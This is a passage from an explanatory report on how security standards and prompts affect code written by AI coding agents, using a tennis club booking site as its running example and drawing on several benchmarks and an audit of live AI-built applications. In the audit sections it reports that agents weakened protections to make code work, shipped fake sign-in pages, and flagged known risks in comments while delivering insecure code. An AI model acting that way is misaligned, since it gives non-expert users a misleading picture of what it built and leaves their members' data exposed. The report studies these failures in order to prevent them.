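The experiment closest to the tennis club's case comes from the software company EPAM Systems. In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*, Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026) had an agent use GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, to build the server side of a tennis court booking system. The agent's instructions were much more detailed than the club secretary's request. They included user stories, a technical specification and a description of every request the server should accept.

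The researchers compared three sets of instructions. The first had no explicit security requirements, and the second added the ASVS in machine-readable form. The third instead added a security model of the booking system, which listed its roles, data and threats, and the rules and tests derived from them. The agent built the system three times with each set, and the researchers ran 221 hidden tests on every version.

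| Instructions | Failed tests in the three runs | Most common result |
|---|---|---|
| No security requirements | 50, 50, 48 | 50 |
| ASVS | 42, 43, 42 | 42 |
| Security model of the booking system | 36, 37, 36 | 36 |

The ASVS reduced failures by 16%, and the security model reduced them by 28%. Runs with the same instructions differed by at most two failures, so chance is unlikely to explain these reductions for this model and application.

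Grynets and colleagues cite version 5.0.0 of the ASVS but don't state a level. If the agent received the whole standard, it had to find the relevant items among 345 requirements. The experiment therefore can't show whether L1 would have worked as well as L2, or whether a shorter selection would have worked better than either.

The next table gives the most common results by type of test.

| Type of test | Tests | No security requirements | ASVS | Security model |
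|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business logic | 43 | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Conformance to the specified interface | 34 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Input validation | 38 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Authorization | 30 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Administrator safety | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Strictness about data formats | 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Transport security | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Authentication | 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign-in tokens | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error handling | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
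| Five other types | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the failures are failures to conform to the interface, not security flaws. For example, a server can correctly refuse a dangerous request but send the refusal in the wrong format. Without the conformance tests, code written with no security requirements had 37 failures, compared with 29 with the ASVS and 22 with the security model.

The ASVS removed both authorization failures and two of the nine input validation failures. It did little for business logic, where 15 failures remained. The researchers explain that the rules at stake were specific to the booking system:

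- A manager may control only the courts they manage.
- Nobody may demote the last administrator.
- A booking must keep the price that applied when the member made it.
- Nobody may reopen a booking that has reached a final state.

The ASVS calls for written rules on such matters, but an agent that follows it still has to guess the rules. The security model included them, and business logic failures fell to nine.

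The comparison favored agents that had read the ASVS, because the researchers based their security tests partly on it. They also developed both the security model and the benchmark. The agent never saw the tests, but the security model may have spelled out some of the rules they checked. The experiment covered only one application and one AI model, and even the best instructions left 36 failures.

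Nobody at the tennis club could write such a security model, but an AI system might draft one. Grynets and colleagues gave a language-model pipeline a description of a browser isolation system, which keeps web browsing apart from a user's own computer. Without seeing an existing list of 11 threats and six risks, the pipeline fully identified five of the threats and four of the risks, and partly identified the rest. The researchers conclude that an expert should review the draft. They didn't test whether code based on the draft would be safer, and their description of the system was far more detailed than "build a booking site for our tennis club".

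### Requirements selected for each task

An agent doesn't need a whole standard if something else can pick out the relevant parts. Farinha tested a server that does this. The agent sends a description of the task, and the server matches terms in the description to topics such as input validation and returns the requirements for a chosen level.

The requirements come from a manual that Farinha wrote, which has three levels, L1 to L3, like the ASVS. An organisation following it would choose the level based on the program's exposure, the sensitivity of its data and the harm a failure could do. The benchmarks don't give this information, so Farinha used L2 for every task.

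The first benchmark, DualGauge, consists of short programming tasks, and a language model judges most of the test results. The coding agent Claude Code wrote 59 Python programs with the requirements and 59 without them.

| Programs that passed | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| All security tests | 26 (44.1%) | 46 (78.0%) |
| All functional tests | 25 (42.4%) | 20 (33.9%) |
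| All tests of both kinds | 12 (20.3%) | 18 (30.5%) |

Some of the improvement came from supplying missing requirements. In log injection, an attacker enters text that creates a false entry in the program's log. The agent failed all nine log injection tests without the requirements and passed all nine with them. The server's answers contained no source code, so the agent must already have been able to write code that prevents the attack.

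The result for code that both works and is secure is less certain. Eight tasks improved on this measure and two got worse. If the requirements had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

The second benchmark, BaxBench, has 28 tasks that each call for a complete server-side application, and it tests the finished applications by running real exploits against them. Here Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each application in a single response, from a prompt that included requirements a separate agent had selected after consulting the server.

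| Result | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Working, and no attack succeeded | 17 | 18 |
| Working, but an attack succeeded | 9 | 3 |
| Failed a functional test | 2 | 7 |

The share of working applications that were secure rose from 65% to 86%, but the number that were both working and secure rose by only one. The share rose mainly because fewer working applications had an exploitable flaw.

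Claude Code also built the applications in two different web frameworks. The share of working applications that were secure rose again, from 70% to 83% in one framework and from 75% to 84% in the other. But the number of applications that both worked and were secure fell slightly, from 16 to 15 and from 18 to 16.

For someone who can't read code, a program that fails visibly may still be better than one that works and has a hidden flaw. But if members can't sign in, the club secretary may tell the agent to remove whatever is blocking them, and the agent may remove the protection.

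The evidence has several weaknesses. Farinha designed the manual, the selection method and the server, and no outside experts have reviewed the requirements. He ran each task only once under each condition. He also spent a day adjusting the agent's instructions and test settings on DualGauge tasks, 33 of which were among the 59 in the final test. In two tasks, the DualGauge judge mistakenly marked every security test as passed by reading code that hadn't run.

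The server's answers ran from 45,000 to 76,000 characters. In 41 of the 59 DualGauge sessions, Claude Code saved the answer to a file and the agent read only part of it. Selecting requirements therefore didn't fully solve the problem of a long list, although security still improved. Farinha didn't test a shorter answer, which might work better or might leave out something important.

### Why strict code fails functional tests

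In the BaxBench experiment with single responses, six applications written with the requirements failed functional tests that their counterparts written without them had passed. Two had ordinary mistakes, such as using a library that wasn't installed. The other four were stricter than the tests allowed.

One of the four applications required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test tried to register a user with the password "pass1". The application refused, so the benchmark counted it as broken. Farinha cites NIST password guidelines that support a minimum of eight characters, so the error was arguably in the test.

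Another application rejected a sign-in request because the test sent a name along with the email address and password that the specification called for. Rejecting unexpected fields can stop a member from marking their own fee as paid, but here it kept a legitimate user out.

The remaining two would not start with the benchmark's 11-character secret key and rejected a request with no stated content type.

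To see how much such conflicts mattered, Farinha reran the tests on the applications Claude Code had built, this time with longer passwords and keys and valid card numbers. In one framework, 20 applications built with the requirements were working and secure, compared with 17 built without them. In the other, each group had 19. These results favour the requirements more than the first run did, but he chose the changes after seeing which tests had failed.

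The tests are not to blame for every failure. On DualGauge, 23 programs passed all the security tests only when the agent had the requirements, and 17 of these failed at least one functional test. For seven of the 17, Farinha attributes the failure to code that enforced a security requirement the test didn't expect. He found a published source that supports the stricter code in only one of the seven. In the other six, the agent's choice was defensible, but no standard set the limit it enforced.

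A general requirement often leaves such limits to the agent. In one task, the agent had to write a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. After reading the requirements, it wrote a program that would not calculate any number beyond the 100,000th. A limit makes sense, since a huge input could keep the program running indefinitely, but neither the task nor the requirements gave that figure. On the club's site, a limit chosen this way could reject a member's long surname or a large photo of a receipt.

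Writing the limit into the request would prevent many of these conflicts. If the specification requires passwords to have eight characters, the agent, the functional tests and the security tests can all use the same number.

Functional tests also miss some benefits of strict code. Farinha searched the BaxBench applications for protections that earn no credit on any test. Of the 28 applications written with the requirements, 16 limited how much users could demand from the server and five locked an account after repeated failed sign-ins. None of the applications written without the requirements did either. A text search can't show that the protections work, and some can create problems. An account lockout, for example, could let a stranger keep the treasurer out by repeatedly entering a wrong password.

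The agent can also follow every requirement and still miss a danger that isn't on the list. One BaxBench application had to process search patterns from users, and a malicious pattern can take so long to process that it overloads the server. None of the 41 requirements returned for the task covered this attack, and the application was vulnerable with or without them.

### Short reminders and exact hints

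A standard should be judged against the simplest alternative, telling the agent to write secure code. BaxBench publishes scores for three prompts. One doesn't mention security, one adds a general reminder to follow security best practices, and one tells the model to avoid the specific weaknesses that the tests check for. Farinha gives the scores for Claude Opus 4.5 from the benchmark's leaderboard as of 4 October 2026, averaged across 14 combinations of language and framework. The last column is the secure and working share divided by the working share.

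| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| Instructions to avoid the tested weaknesses | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

The general reminder raised the share of applications that were both working and secure by 10 percentage points. Naming the exact weaknesses added only 2.5 points more, partly because more applications failed the functional tests. BaxBench uses the exact instructions to estimate the most that a prompt alone could achieve. It describes them as unrealistic because a developer would have to anticipate every vulnerability in the application.

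These scores weaken the case for Farinha's method. With his requirements, 18 of 21 working applications (86%) were secure, compared with 78% for the general reminder on the leaderboard, which would be about 16 of 21. The gap of two applications could easily be due to chance or to differences between his test and the leaderboard's, since he didn't test the general reminder himself.

However, the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested all had a general reminder about security, and most of their working solutions were still insecure. The researchers then tried two more specific kinds of help with Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, on their 186 tasks. In one, the agent chose the most relevant weaknesses from a list of CWE entries before writing code. In the other, the researchers told it which entries the task would test.

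| Instructions | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Reminder, and the agent chooses the weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Reminder, and the prompt gives the tested weaknesses | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Telling the agent exactly which weaknesses to avoid added only about six working and secure solutions. Nearly three-quarters of its working solutions were still insecure. Not knowing which kind of weakness to avoid therefore can't explain most of these failures.

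One possible explanation is that the agent lacked the ability to prevent the danger. Another is that the name of a weakness gives too little information about what to build. In the Django password task, for example, an agent given the label "observable timing discrepancy" (CWE-208) would learn that response times matter, but not that it should run a dummy comparison. A requirement that attackers can't identify usernames from response times is closer to a description of the finished program, but the researchers didn't test such instructions.

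When the agent chose the weaknesses itself, it selected about seven per task but often missed the right one, although most tasks tested only one. Its selections included about 67% of the tested weaknesses for working solutions that were secure, compared with 56% for working solutions that were insecure. An agent given a long standard may therefore fail to find the relevant part.

Unexpectedly, on tasks that the agent solved under all three sets of instructions, its solutions were slightly more secure when it chose the weaknesses itself than when it was given the correct ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that making the choice may help the agent understand the risk in context. But about 13 fewer solutions worked when the agent chose, perhaps because it focused too much on security and neglected other requirements.

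The five general principles that Wang and colleagues gave their models, such as validating all input, using established cryptographic libraries and giving users only the access they need, had even less effect on average. Five models each attempted 105 Java tasks, and the number of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 27 to 30 out of 525.

The models differed in ways the average does not show. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 each produced about three more working and secure solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two fewer, and its total number of working solutions fell from 17 to 10. With so few successes, these changes are weak evidence about any one model.

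The principles may also have been a poor match for the tasks. More than half of the 105 tasks involved log injection, but the advice on logs was to keep sensitive data out of them. The only principle that covers log injection is a broad one about encoding output for its context. Farinha's agent did far better on log injection with its selected requirements, but it used a newer model on different tasks, so comparing the results isn't a fair test of whether specific advice works better than general advice.

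### What the agents received

The experiments are easier to interpret when they are arranged by the kind of instruction, from a general reminder to the exact weaknesses.

| Instruction | Experiment | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | BaxBench leaderboard, in Farinha | Working and secure | 56.1% | 66.1% |
| Five principles | Wang and colleagues | Working and secure | 5.1% | 5.7% |
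| The ASVS | Grynets and colleagues | Failures in 221 tests | 50 | 42 |
| Requirements selected for the task | Farinha, DualGauge | Working and secure | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| Requirements selected for the task | Farinha, BaxBench | Working and secure | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |
| Rules for one application | Grynets and colleagues | Failures in 221 tests | 50 | 36 |
| CWE entries that the task tests | Zhao and colleagues | Working and secure | 11.8% (with a general reminder) | 15.1% |
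| Instructions to avoid the tested weaknesses | BaxBench leaderboard, in Farinha | Working and secure | 56.1% | 68.6% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the experiments used different models, tasks and tests. But within individual experiments, rules for the booking system worked better than the ASVS, and BaxBench's exact instructions worked better than its general reminder. Specific advice seems to help more, though someone has to know enough about the program to write it.

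None of these experiments gave an agent only the name of a standard. An instruction such as "follow the ASVS" relies on what the model learned about the standard in training. Because OWASP renumbered and reworded the requirements in version 5.0.0, a model might use an older version or mix old and new requirements. Supplying the text avoids this problem but gives the agent much more to read. How much better agents do with the text than with the name alone is unknown, but it would be easy to test.

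### The comparisons still missing

No experiment here compares the four candidate standards with one another. Only the ASVS appears in something like its published form. Wang and colleagues used principles derived from OWASP and CWE material, and Zhao and colleagues used individual CWE entries. Neither gave an agent the OWASP Top 10 or the CWE Top 25 as a list to follow. There is therefore no evidence here that the ASVS makes agents write safer code than the Top 25 does.

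The experiments also didn't test SEI CERT rules or MISRA C, a set of coding rules common in cars and other safety-critical systems. CERT's examples of correct code could help an agent that knows about a danger but handles it badly. Rules about memory may help less, since Wu and colleagues' agents already did better on memory errors. Researchers could test CERT's C++ rules with DualGauge, which includes C++ tasks.

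There is also no comparison of how agents perform under L1, L2 and L3. Farinha used L2 throughout, and a stricter level might improve security, break more programs or do both. For now, the choice of level has to rest on what each level requires.

A fair comparison of the standards would need tests that aren't based mainly on any one of them, because tests based on CWE entries would favour the Top 25 and tests based on the ASVS would favour the ASVS. The comparison should also include the one-line reminder, since a standard that does no better than the reminder isn't worth the extra reading.

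Farinha calculates that, with 28 tasks, he had only about a 14% chance of detecting an improvement of 12.5 percentage points, the gain BaxBench reports for its exact instructions. The differences between two good standards are probably smaller, so a useful comparison would also need hundreds of tasks and several runs of each.

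## How strict to be, from throwaway prototype to production service

The tennis club's booking site could begin as a demo on the secretary's laptop, become a trial that members use for a season, and then a service that other clubs pay for. Much of the code might stay the same throughout, but a flaw that may harm nobody in the demo could expose thousands of people in the paid service. A default standard therefore needs a way to decide how many of its requirements apply at each stage.

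### Facts that should move the bar

Exposure means who can reach the program. If a demo accepts connections only from the laptop it runs on, an attacker has to get into that laptop first, whereas anyone can try to sign in to a program at a public web address. Microsoft's *Appendix U*, an older questionnaire for rating the risk of business applications, includes a question on whether users are internal or external.

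Harvard University's *Risk Classification* puts most personal data in Level 3, which is for information that would do moderate harm if exposed and that only people with a need to know may see. By that standard, the club's member list needs real protection, even though names and phone numbers may look harmless because some clubs print them in a booklet.

Different data also need different kinds of protection. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to identify which failure they fear for each category of data. The club would mainly fear phone numbers being leaked and court bookings, which may be public anyway, being lost on a Saturday morning.

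The UK Government's *Assessing the importance of service assets* lists reputational damage, financial loss, regulatory penalties and danger to the public as possible harms, and recommends assessing them while gathering requirements. That phase never happens with a silent request. OWASP also includes the effect on other applications. If the treasurer's accounting program reads fee payments from the booking site, a member who can mark their own fee as paid can also corrupt the club's accounts.

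The program's expected life is the weakest guide to how strict to be, because it is only a forecast. A site that is online for one weekend exposes the same phone numbers as one that runs for ten years. Expected life should mainly affect controls that become more useful the longer a program runs, such as a schedule for replacing old components.

### Turning the facts into a level

Farinha's manual, *Security by Design - Theory of Everything* (SbD-ToE), offers one way to turn such facts into a level. An organisation scores each application on exposure, sensitive data and impact, and the combined scores give one of the manual's own levels, L1 to L3. The scoring doesn't include the application's expected life.

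Farinha's paper describes the method without point values, so the values below are invented. Each axis is scored from 1 to 3. A total of 3 or 4 gives L1, 5 to 7 gives L2, and 8 or 9 gives L3.

| Version of the site | Exposure | Sensitive data | Impact | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo on the secretary's laptop, with invented members | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | L1 |
| Club pilot at a public address, with real members | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | L2 |
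| Paid service for forty clubs | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | L2 |

The biggest change comes when the site moves off the laptop, before anyone pays for it. The pilot and the paid service end up at the same level, although a failure of the paid service would affect far more people. If L3 began at 7 instead of 8, the paid service would need L3. Anyone who publishes such a scheme as a default therefore has to publish the cutoffs too.

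A total also doesn't show which factors produced it. Suppose a coach uses a program on a laptop to keep medical notes about junior players. The program scores 1 for exposure, 3 for data and 2 for impact, which gives it a total of 6, the same as the pilot. But the coach mainly needs to encrypt the laptop's disk, while the pilot needs careful checks on who can open which receipt.

In Farinha's scheme, a regulatory regime can make requirements mandatory at any risk level. A service that takes card payments, for example, has to follow the card industry's rules even if its operator rates it as low risk.

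The security firm Secodis uses a table instead of a total:

| Criticality | Internal application | Application on the internet |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very high |
| Medium | Standard | High |
| Low | Standard | Standard |

The demo would get "standard". The pilot's rating depends on whether the club considers the site's criticality low or medium. Someone who thinks a tennis site is unimportant will choose low, and then moving the site to a public address doesn't change the rating. The table has no separate axis for data, so the club can easily overlook the hundreds of phone numbers the site holds.

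*LightSC* (2024) describes a tool based on an extension of an ANSSI method. It combines a system's connectivity with its existing protection to get an exposure level, then combines exposure with impact to get a security class. This is useful for grading a finished system, but less so for an agent that hasn't written any code and still has to decide what protection to build. To choose how strict to be, the agent should look at connectivity alone.

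Each level still needs specific requirements. For the booking site, it would be reasonable to hold the demo to a short list of minimum security requirements, the pilot to ASVS L1 plus the L2 requirements that an agent can meet in code, and the paid service to all applicable L2 requirements. A company with forty paying clubs can afford virus scanning and separate log storage, though a single club probably can't.

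### Two hundred applications that went live

A lenient standard for prototypes does little harm if prototypes stay private. Deng and colleagues provide the best evidence on what happens when AI-built applications go online.

The researchers began with 74,800 GitHub repositories that contained traces of Claude Code or Lovable. They removed tutorials and projects that were very small, very large or poorly documented. From the rest, they kept projects in which AI had made the first contribution and written at least 90% of both the contributions and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, of which 1,007 (11.1%) had a working link to a live version.

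The researchers then audited a random sample of 200 live web applications four times each, running each of two agents with each of two sets of security skills. The audits produced 11,150 reports, which came to 2,125 possible vulnerabilities after duplicates were removed. Another agent traced each one through the code and tried harmless attacks on the live sites, which left 1,287. Two researchers independently reviewed these and agreed on 1,186.

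Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and half of those had six or more. The researchers rated 66% of the vulnerabilities as critical or high severity. One application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large volume of customer information.

Among the 200 applications, smaller ones had fewer vulnerabilities in total but more per line of code. Those with up to 5,000 lines had 0.85 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.22 for those with more than 20,000. A prototype therefore isn't safe just because it is small, though only 15 applications were in the smallest group.

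The researchers also examined the code and its history to work out how each vulnerability arose.

| How the vulnerability arose | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a security rule that the request didn't mention | 658 | 55.5% |
| The agent designed the feature for a demo | 174 | 14.7% |
| The agent added a protection in one place but not in others | 110 | 9.3% |
| The agent fixed a fault by weakening a protection | 100 | 8.4% |
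| The agent left a security task to the user | 72 | 6.1% |
| The agent postponed a security task and never returned to it | 50 | 4.2% |
| The agent relied on something that doesn't exist, such as an invented library function | 13 | 1.1% |
| The instructions themselves were insecure | 9 | 0.8% |

More than half of the vulnerabilities came from unstated rules, which a default standard is supposed to state. Three other rows describe habits that might be acceptable in a prototype: designing for a demo, weakening a protection to get something working, and postponing a task. Together they account for 324 vulnerabilities, or 27%.

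In one live application, the sign-in code looked up the user's email address and let them in without checking a password, with a comment to add the check once the database had a password field. In another live application, the agent stored secret sign-in tokens in the browser in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and labelled it "for demo" in a comment. Neither shortcut would have mattered much on a laptop with invented users.

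The 91% figure is less certain as an estimate for AI-built software in general, because every project was open source and nearly all came from two tools. A working link also doesn't show that an application had real users. Some people put a demo online to show what they can do, and a serious flaw in a demo with no data may harm nobody.

Claude Code built many of the applications and was also one of the auditing agents, which could have biased the results. The researchers added a second agent and human reviewers partly for that reason. Two outside security researchers also examined 20 repositories and found no vulnerabilities that the audit had missed.

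### The same tasks, repeated

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the flaws would come back under different conditions. They selected 70 vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They then checked by hand whether the agent had made the same or a similar mistake.

In the baseline condition, the agent ran on GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, and received a short prompt like one a non-expert might write. Each of the other seven conditions changed one thing. None of the prompts mentioned the flaw. With eight conditions and three attempts at each, the experiment had 1,680 runs.

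| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Prompt also says "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Agent has a security-hardening skill | 25 | 11.9% |
| Prompt also asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt also asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
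| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code cut the number of returning flaws by more than half. The secretary could make that request without knowing anything about security, and it worked about as well as the security skill, which applies even if the user says nothing. A stronger model and a request for a self-review made almost no difference.

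Asking for production-ready code in the prompt and using the skill each reduced flaws that come from treating a program as a demo, from 13 of 42 baseline runs to 5 of 42. The skill did not reduce flaws caused by postponed security tasks, which appeared in 6 of 21 runs both with and without it. Asking for production-ready code reduced them to 3 of 21.

Unstated-rule violations made up a smaller share of the sample than of the audit. If each type of mistake had the same weight as in the audit, the flaw would have returned in about 25% of baseline runs and 8% of runs with "ready for production", so oversampling rarer mistakes doesn't explain the improvement.

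The poor result for the detailed prompt is more surprising. After reading records of the agent's work, the researchers concluded that technical instructions made it follow the request more literally and use less of its own judgement about security. They didn't test this explanation separately. Alternatively, the detailed description of the original feature may have led the agent to reproduce that feature's insecure design.

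This result seems to conflict with EPAM's booking-system experiment, where the most detailed instructions produced the fewest failures, but EPAM's extra detail was about security, while this prompt added only technical detail. A long technical specification that doesn't say who may see which data could produce less secure code than a one-sentence prompt.

The agent had recognised the risk in 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, but it often added a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem. A professional might act on a comment in the code, but the club secretary would never see it.

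Every task was one where an agent had already made a serious mistake, so 25.7% isn't the failure rate for ordinary features. The experiment also counted only the original flaw and similar ones. An agent that avoided these but introduced a different flaw, or wrote a secure feature that didn't work, wouldn't have counted as failing. No prompt described the program as a throwaway demo, so the results don't show whether doing so would make the code worse.

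### The argument over prototypes

A prototype helps people decide whether they want the program at all. The secretary may learn within an hour that members would rather keep using the paper sheet, and any security work on the site would then be wasted. Only 11% of the applications in Deng and colleagues' collection had a working public link, so this outcome may be common.

Strict requirements can also make a prototype less useful. In one of Farinha's experiments, 21 of the 28 applications written with his L2 requirements turned off their automatic documentation pages, while none of those written without them did. Turning the pages off hides information from attackers on a public site, but a developer trying out a prototype might want them. Strict rules on passwords and keys can also interrupt a demo that uses no real data.

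The opposing argument is that people put prototypes online without fixing them. Code comments about "demo" encryption and missing password checks in live applications support this. The median time between the first and last change to these applications was also 8.4 days, which leaves little time for a separate stage to replace the shortcuts.

In a professional team, a reviewer might catch an unfinished sign-in page before launch. Deng and colleagues point out that AI-built projects often have no review stage, and that agents leave security checks to users who don't know how to do them.

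They advise treating generated applications as prototypes and not casually exposing them to real users. This is sensible for someone who knows the advice, but a default has to protect people who don't, such as the secretary who asked for a booking site rather than a prototype.

Both sides have a point, because they are imagining different situations. A lax security standard makes sense if the program will probably stay private or if someone competent will check it before launch, but much less sense if the program goes straight from the agent to the public.

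### The cost of waiting

A simple calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose an agent can add a control now at cost *c* or leave it out. Let *p* be the chance that the program goes live, and *q* the chance that nobody notices the gap before then. If nobody notices, the average loss is *L*, which allows for the chance that no attacker finds the gap. If someone notices, adding the control later costs *r*.

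Leaving the control out can have three results:

- The program never goes live, with probability 1 − *p*, and the gap costs nothing.
- The program goes live with the gap, with probability *pq*, and the loss is *L*.
- Someone repairs the gap first, with probability *p*(1 − *q*), at cost *r*.

The expected cost of waiting is the sum of these, so the agent should add the control now if

*c* < *p*(*qL* + (1 − *q*)*r*)

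Suppose *L* and *r* are measured in minutes of work, with *p* = 0.11, *q* = 0.5, *L* = 500 and *r* = 20. The threshold is 0.11 × (0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 20) = 0.11 × 260 = 28.6. The agent should add any control that takes less than about 29 minutes in total, including the time lost by anyone it slows down.

All of these values are invented except *p*, which is a rough figure from Deng and colleagues' collection. They counted only applications with a working link in the repository, so they would have missed sites that had already closed or whose owners hadn't published the address. But they also left out very small projects, which may be less likely to go live. The figure is an average, so it may be too low for a particular request. For example, a request to "build a booking site for our tennis club" is almost certainly for a site that people will use.

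The next table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Threshold in minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 28.6 |
| Someone always notices the gap (*q* = 0) | 2.2 |
| Nobody ever notices the gap (*q* = 1) | 55.0 |
| A later repair costs twice as much (*r* = 40) | 29.7 |
| The loss is ten times as large (*L* = 5,000) | 276.1 |
| The program is certain to go live (*p* = 1) | 260.0 |

With these values, the repair cost hardly matters, even if fixing security later costs more, as people often say. Whether anyone notices the gap matters far more. A company that reviews every program before launch can reasonably let its prototypes omit most controls. The tennis club has no such review, so *q* is probably much higher than 0.5.

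The calculation also depends on whose losses count. Members bear most of the harm if their phone numbers leak, but the secretary decides how much time to spend. If the club counts only its own share of the loss, 50 of the 500 minutes, its threshold falls to 3.9 minutes. A default should count the members' losses too, since the members had no say in the request.

The formula assumes that the control prevents the entire loss. If the control would prevent only half of it, the threshold is lower. The formula also treats each control separately, although some, such as a consistent system of permissions, are much harder to add after an agent has written fifty pages of code without them.

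### A floor for every program

A security floor is the set of requirements that apply to all code. It should contain only controls that take very little effort, because it applies even to programs that someone will delete the same afternoon. The following list is a proposal, and the effort figures are estimates for a small program like the booking site.

| Floor requirement | Cost |
|---|---|
| The program accepts connections only from its own computer until someone asks for wider access | One setting, but the secretary can't open the demo on a phone |
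| Demos use invented people and data | The agent writes a few sample records |
| Passwords, keys and backups stay out of the source code and the shared repository | One settings file and a list of files to exclude |
| Text from users never becomes part of a command | Almost no extra code |
| The program hashes any passwords it stores | One call to a standard library |
| The server checks permission for each private record, and refuses if no rule allows access | A condition in each query, and some mistaken refusals |
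| The program contains no fake protection, such as a sign-in page that accepts anyone | The agent has to finish the feature or leave it out |
| The program limits the size of uploaded files and chooses its own file names | A few lines, but the limit may reject a large photo |

Most of these would take no more than a few minutes, well below the threshold of 28.6 minutes. Hashing passwords and keeping user text out of commands would be worth doing even at the lowest threshold in the table, 2.2 minutes, if the agent does them as it writes the code.

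The permission check takes the most work in a larger program, because it affects every page that shows private data. Refusing access by default reduces that work, since the agent doesn't have to ask about each page before continuing. The check adds no work to a script that handles no private records.

Since the demo accepts no outside connections, it doesn't need a sign-in page yet. The agent can let the secretary choose a sample member from a menu, which nobody would mistake for a security feature. The ban on fake protection could slow down a demo if the agent replaced a page that accepts anyone with a complete sign-in system, but the menu would be quicker to build.

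Several useful controls don't belong in the minimum standard. Security logs and limits on password guesses do nothing for a program that only one person can reach, so they can wait until the program goes online.

Multi-factor authentication should wait even longer for most members. If each of the club's 300 members spends two minutes setting it up, the total is 600 minutes, more than the 260-minute threshold for a site that is certain to go live. Setting it up for only the secretary and the treasurer would take four minutes. By this calculation, the pilot should require it only for those two accounts, whose misuse could do the most damage. The pilot would then not fully meet the ASVS requirement, and the agent would have to say so.

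Writing a comment shouldn't be enough for the agent to meet a minimum security requirement. Deng and colleagues recommend blocking the agent from finishing while a risk is unresolved, because their agents so often recognised a danger and shipped the code anyway. If the agent can't meet a minimum requirement, it should stop and tell the user in plain language.

The minimum standard makes a prototype safe to try in private and reduces the damage if someone puts it online too soon, but it isn't enough for a live site. It has no rules on session length, forged requests from other websites, or old components.

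### When to classify the program again

A classification is valid only while the facts behind it are true. Four events should trigger reclassification, which should happen before the change.

The clearest trigger for stricter requirements is a public address. When the secretary says "put it online so the committee can see it", exposure rises from 1 to 3. A temporary link counts too, because it lets people connect from other machines. The requirements that the floor left out then apply, including the limit on password guesses.

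The point when a program starts to hold real people's data is easier to miss, because the program itself doesn't have to change. The secretary might import the club's membership spreadsheet into the laptop demo to make it look realistic. Even if nobody else can reach the program, its files can still leak data. In one project that Deng and colleagues examined, the agent exported database backups and left it to the user to keep them out of the public repository. The user uploaded the backups, which contained names, email addresses and hashed passwords.

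Taking payments increases the possible loss and may make the card industry's rules apply. Even if another company processes the card payments, someone who can change the records may be able to mark an unpaid fee as paid.

Live credentials are keys or passwords that work on a real service, such as the club's email account. A mistake in the demo that may do nothing with a test key could send three hundred emails with a live one, and anyone who copies the live key can use it elsewhere. In another of the audited projects, the agent's standing instructions were to protect an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount, and commit it to the repository. The agent did so, and the key was exposed no matter how experimental the application was.

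A coding agent can notice most of these events if it is involved, such as a request to publish the site, a spreadsheet of members, a payment library or a new key in the settings. But the secretary could copy the folder to a hosting company without telling the agent. If the program accepts only local connections, the copied site probably won't work at first, and the secretary is likely to ask the agent why. The agent should then treat the question as a request for a public address and classify the site again, not just change the setting.

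Before that launch, the agent should also search the code for unfinished work, including comments such as "temporary", "for demo" and "to do". In Deng and colleagues' audit, 45 of the 50 vulnerabilities that came from postponed tasks were critical or high in severity. The agents had marked those tasks as unfinished, so a text search would probably have found many of them.

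## Who decides the threat model when the user is silent

The classification in the previous section helps decide how strict the tennis club's security should be, but not which attackers the site should guard against. The secretary may worry most about members who pry into each other's affairs, or about criminals who want card numbers. If the request mentions neither, someone still has to choose which threat to design for, and the code will differ depending on that choice.

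### One request, two threat models

Suppose the secretary asks for a booking site where members can also pay their fee online.

An agent that plans for curious members assumes that the attacker already has a valid account. It checks who owns each receipt, hides the list of unpaid fees from everyone but the treasurer, and shows a phone number only if its owner has agreed. The query behind the member list might be:

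`SELECT name, CASE WHEN share_phone THEN phone END FROM members`

For a member who hasn't agreed, the database returns the name and an empty value.

An agent that plans for criminals after payment data assumes that the attacker has no account but has plenty of time and automatic tools. It keeps card numbers off the site by sending members to a payment company's page. It marks a fee as paid only after checking the payment company's digital signature on the confirmation. It also tells members' browsers to run only scripts from the club's own server:

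`Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self'`

Without that line, an attacker who slips a script into the site could send members to a fake payment page that collects their card numbers.

The first design could leave card numbers in the club's database, and the second could show receipt 118 to the wrong member. The two aims can also conflict. To catch criminals, the agent might record each member's location and device at sign-in. A nosy committee member who can read that record could work out when another member is away from home.

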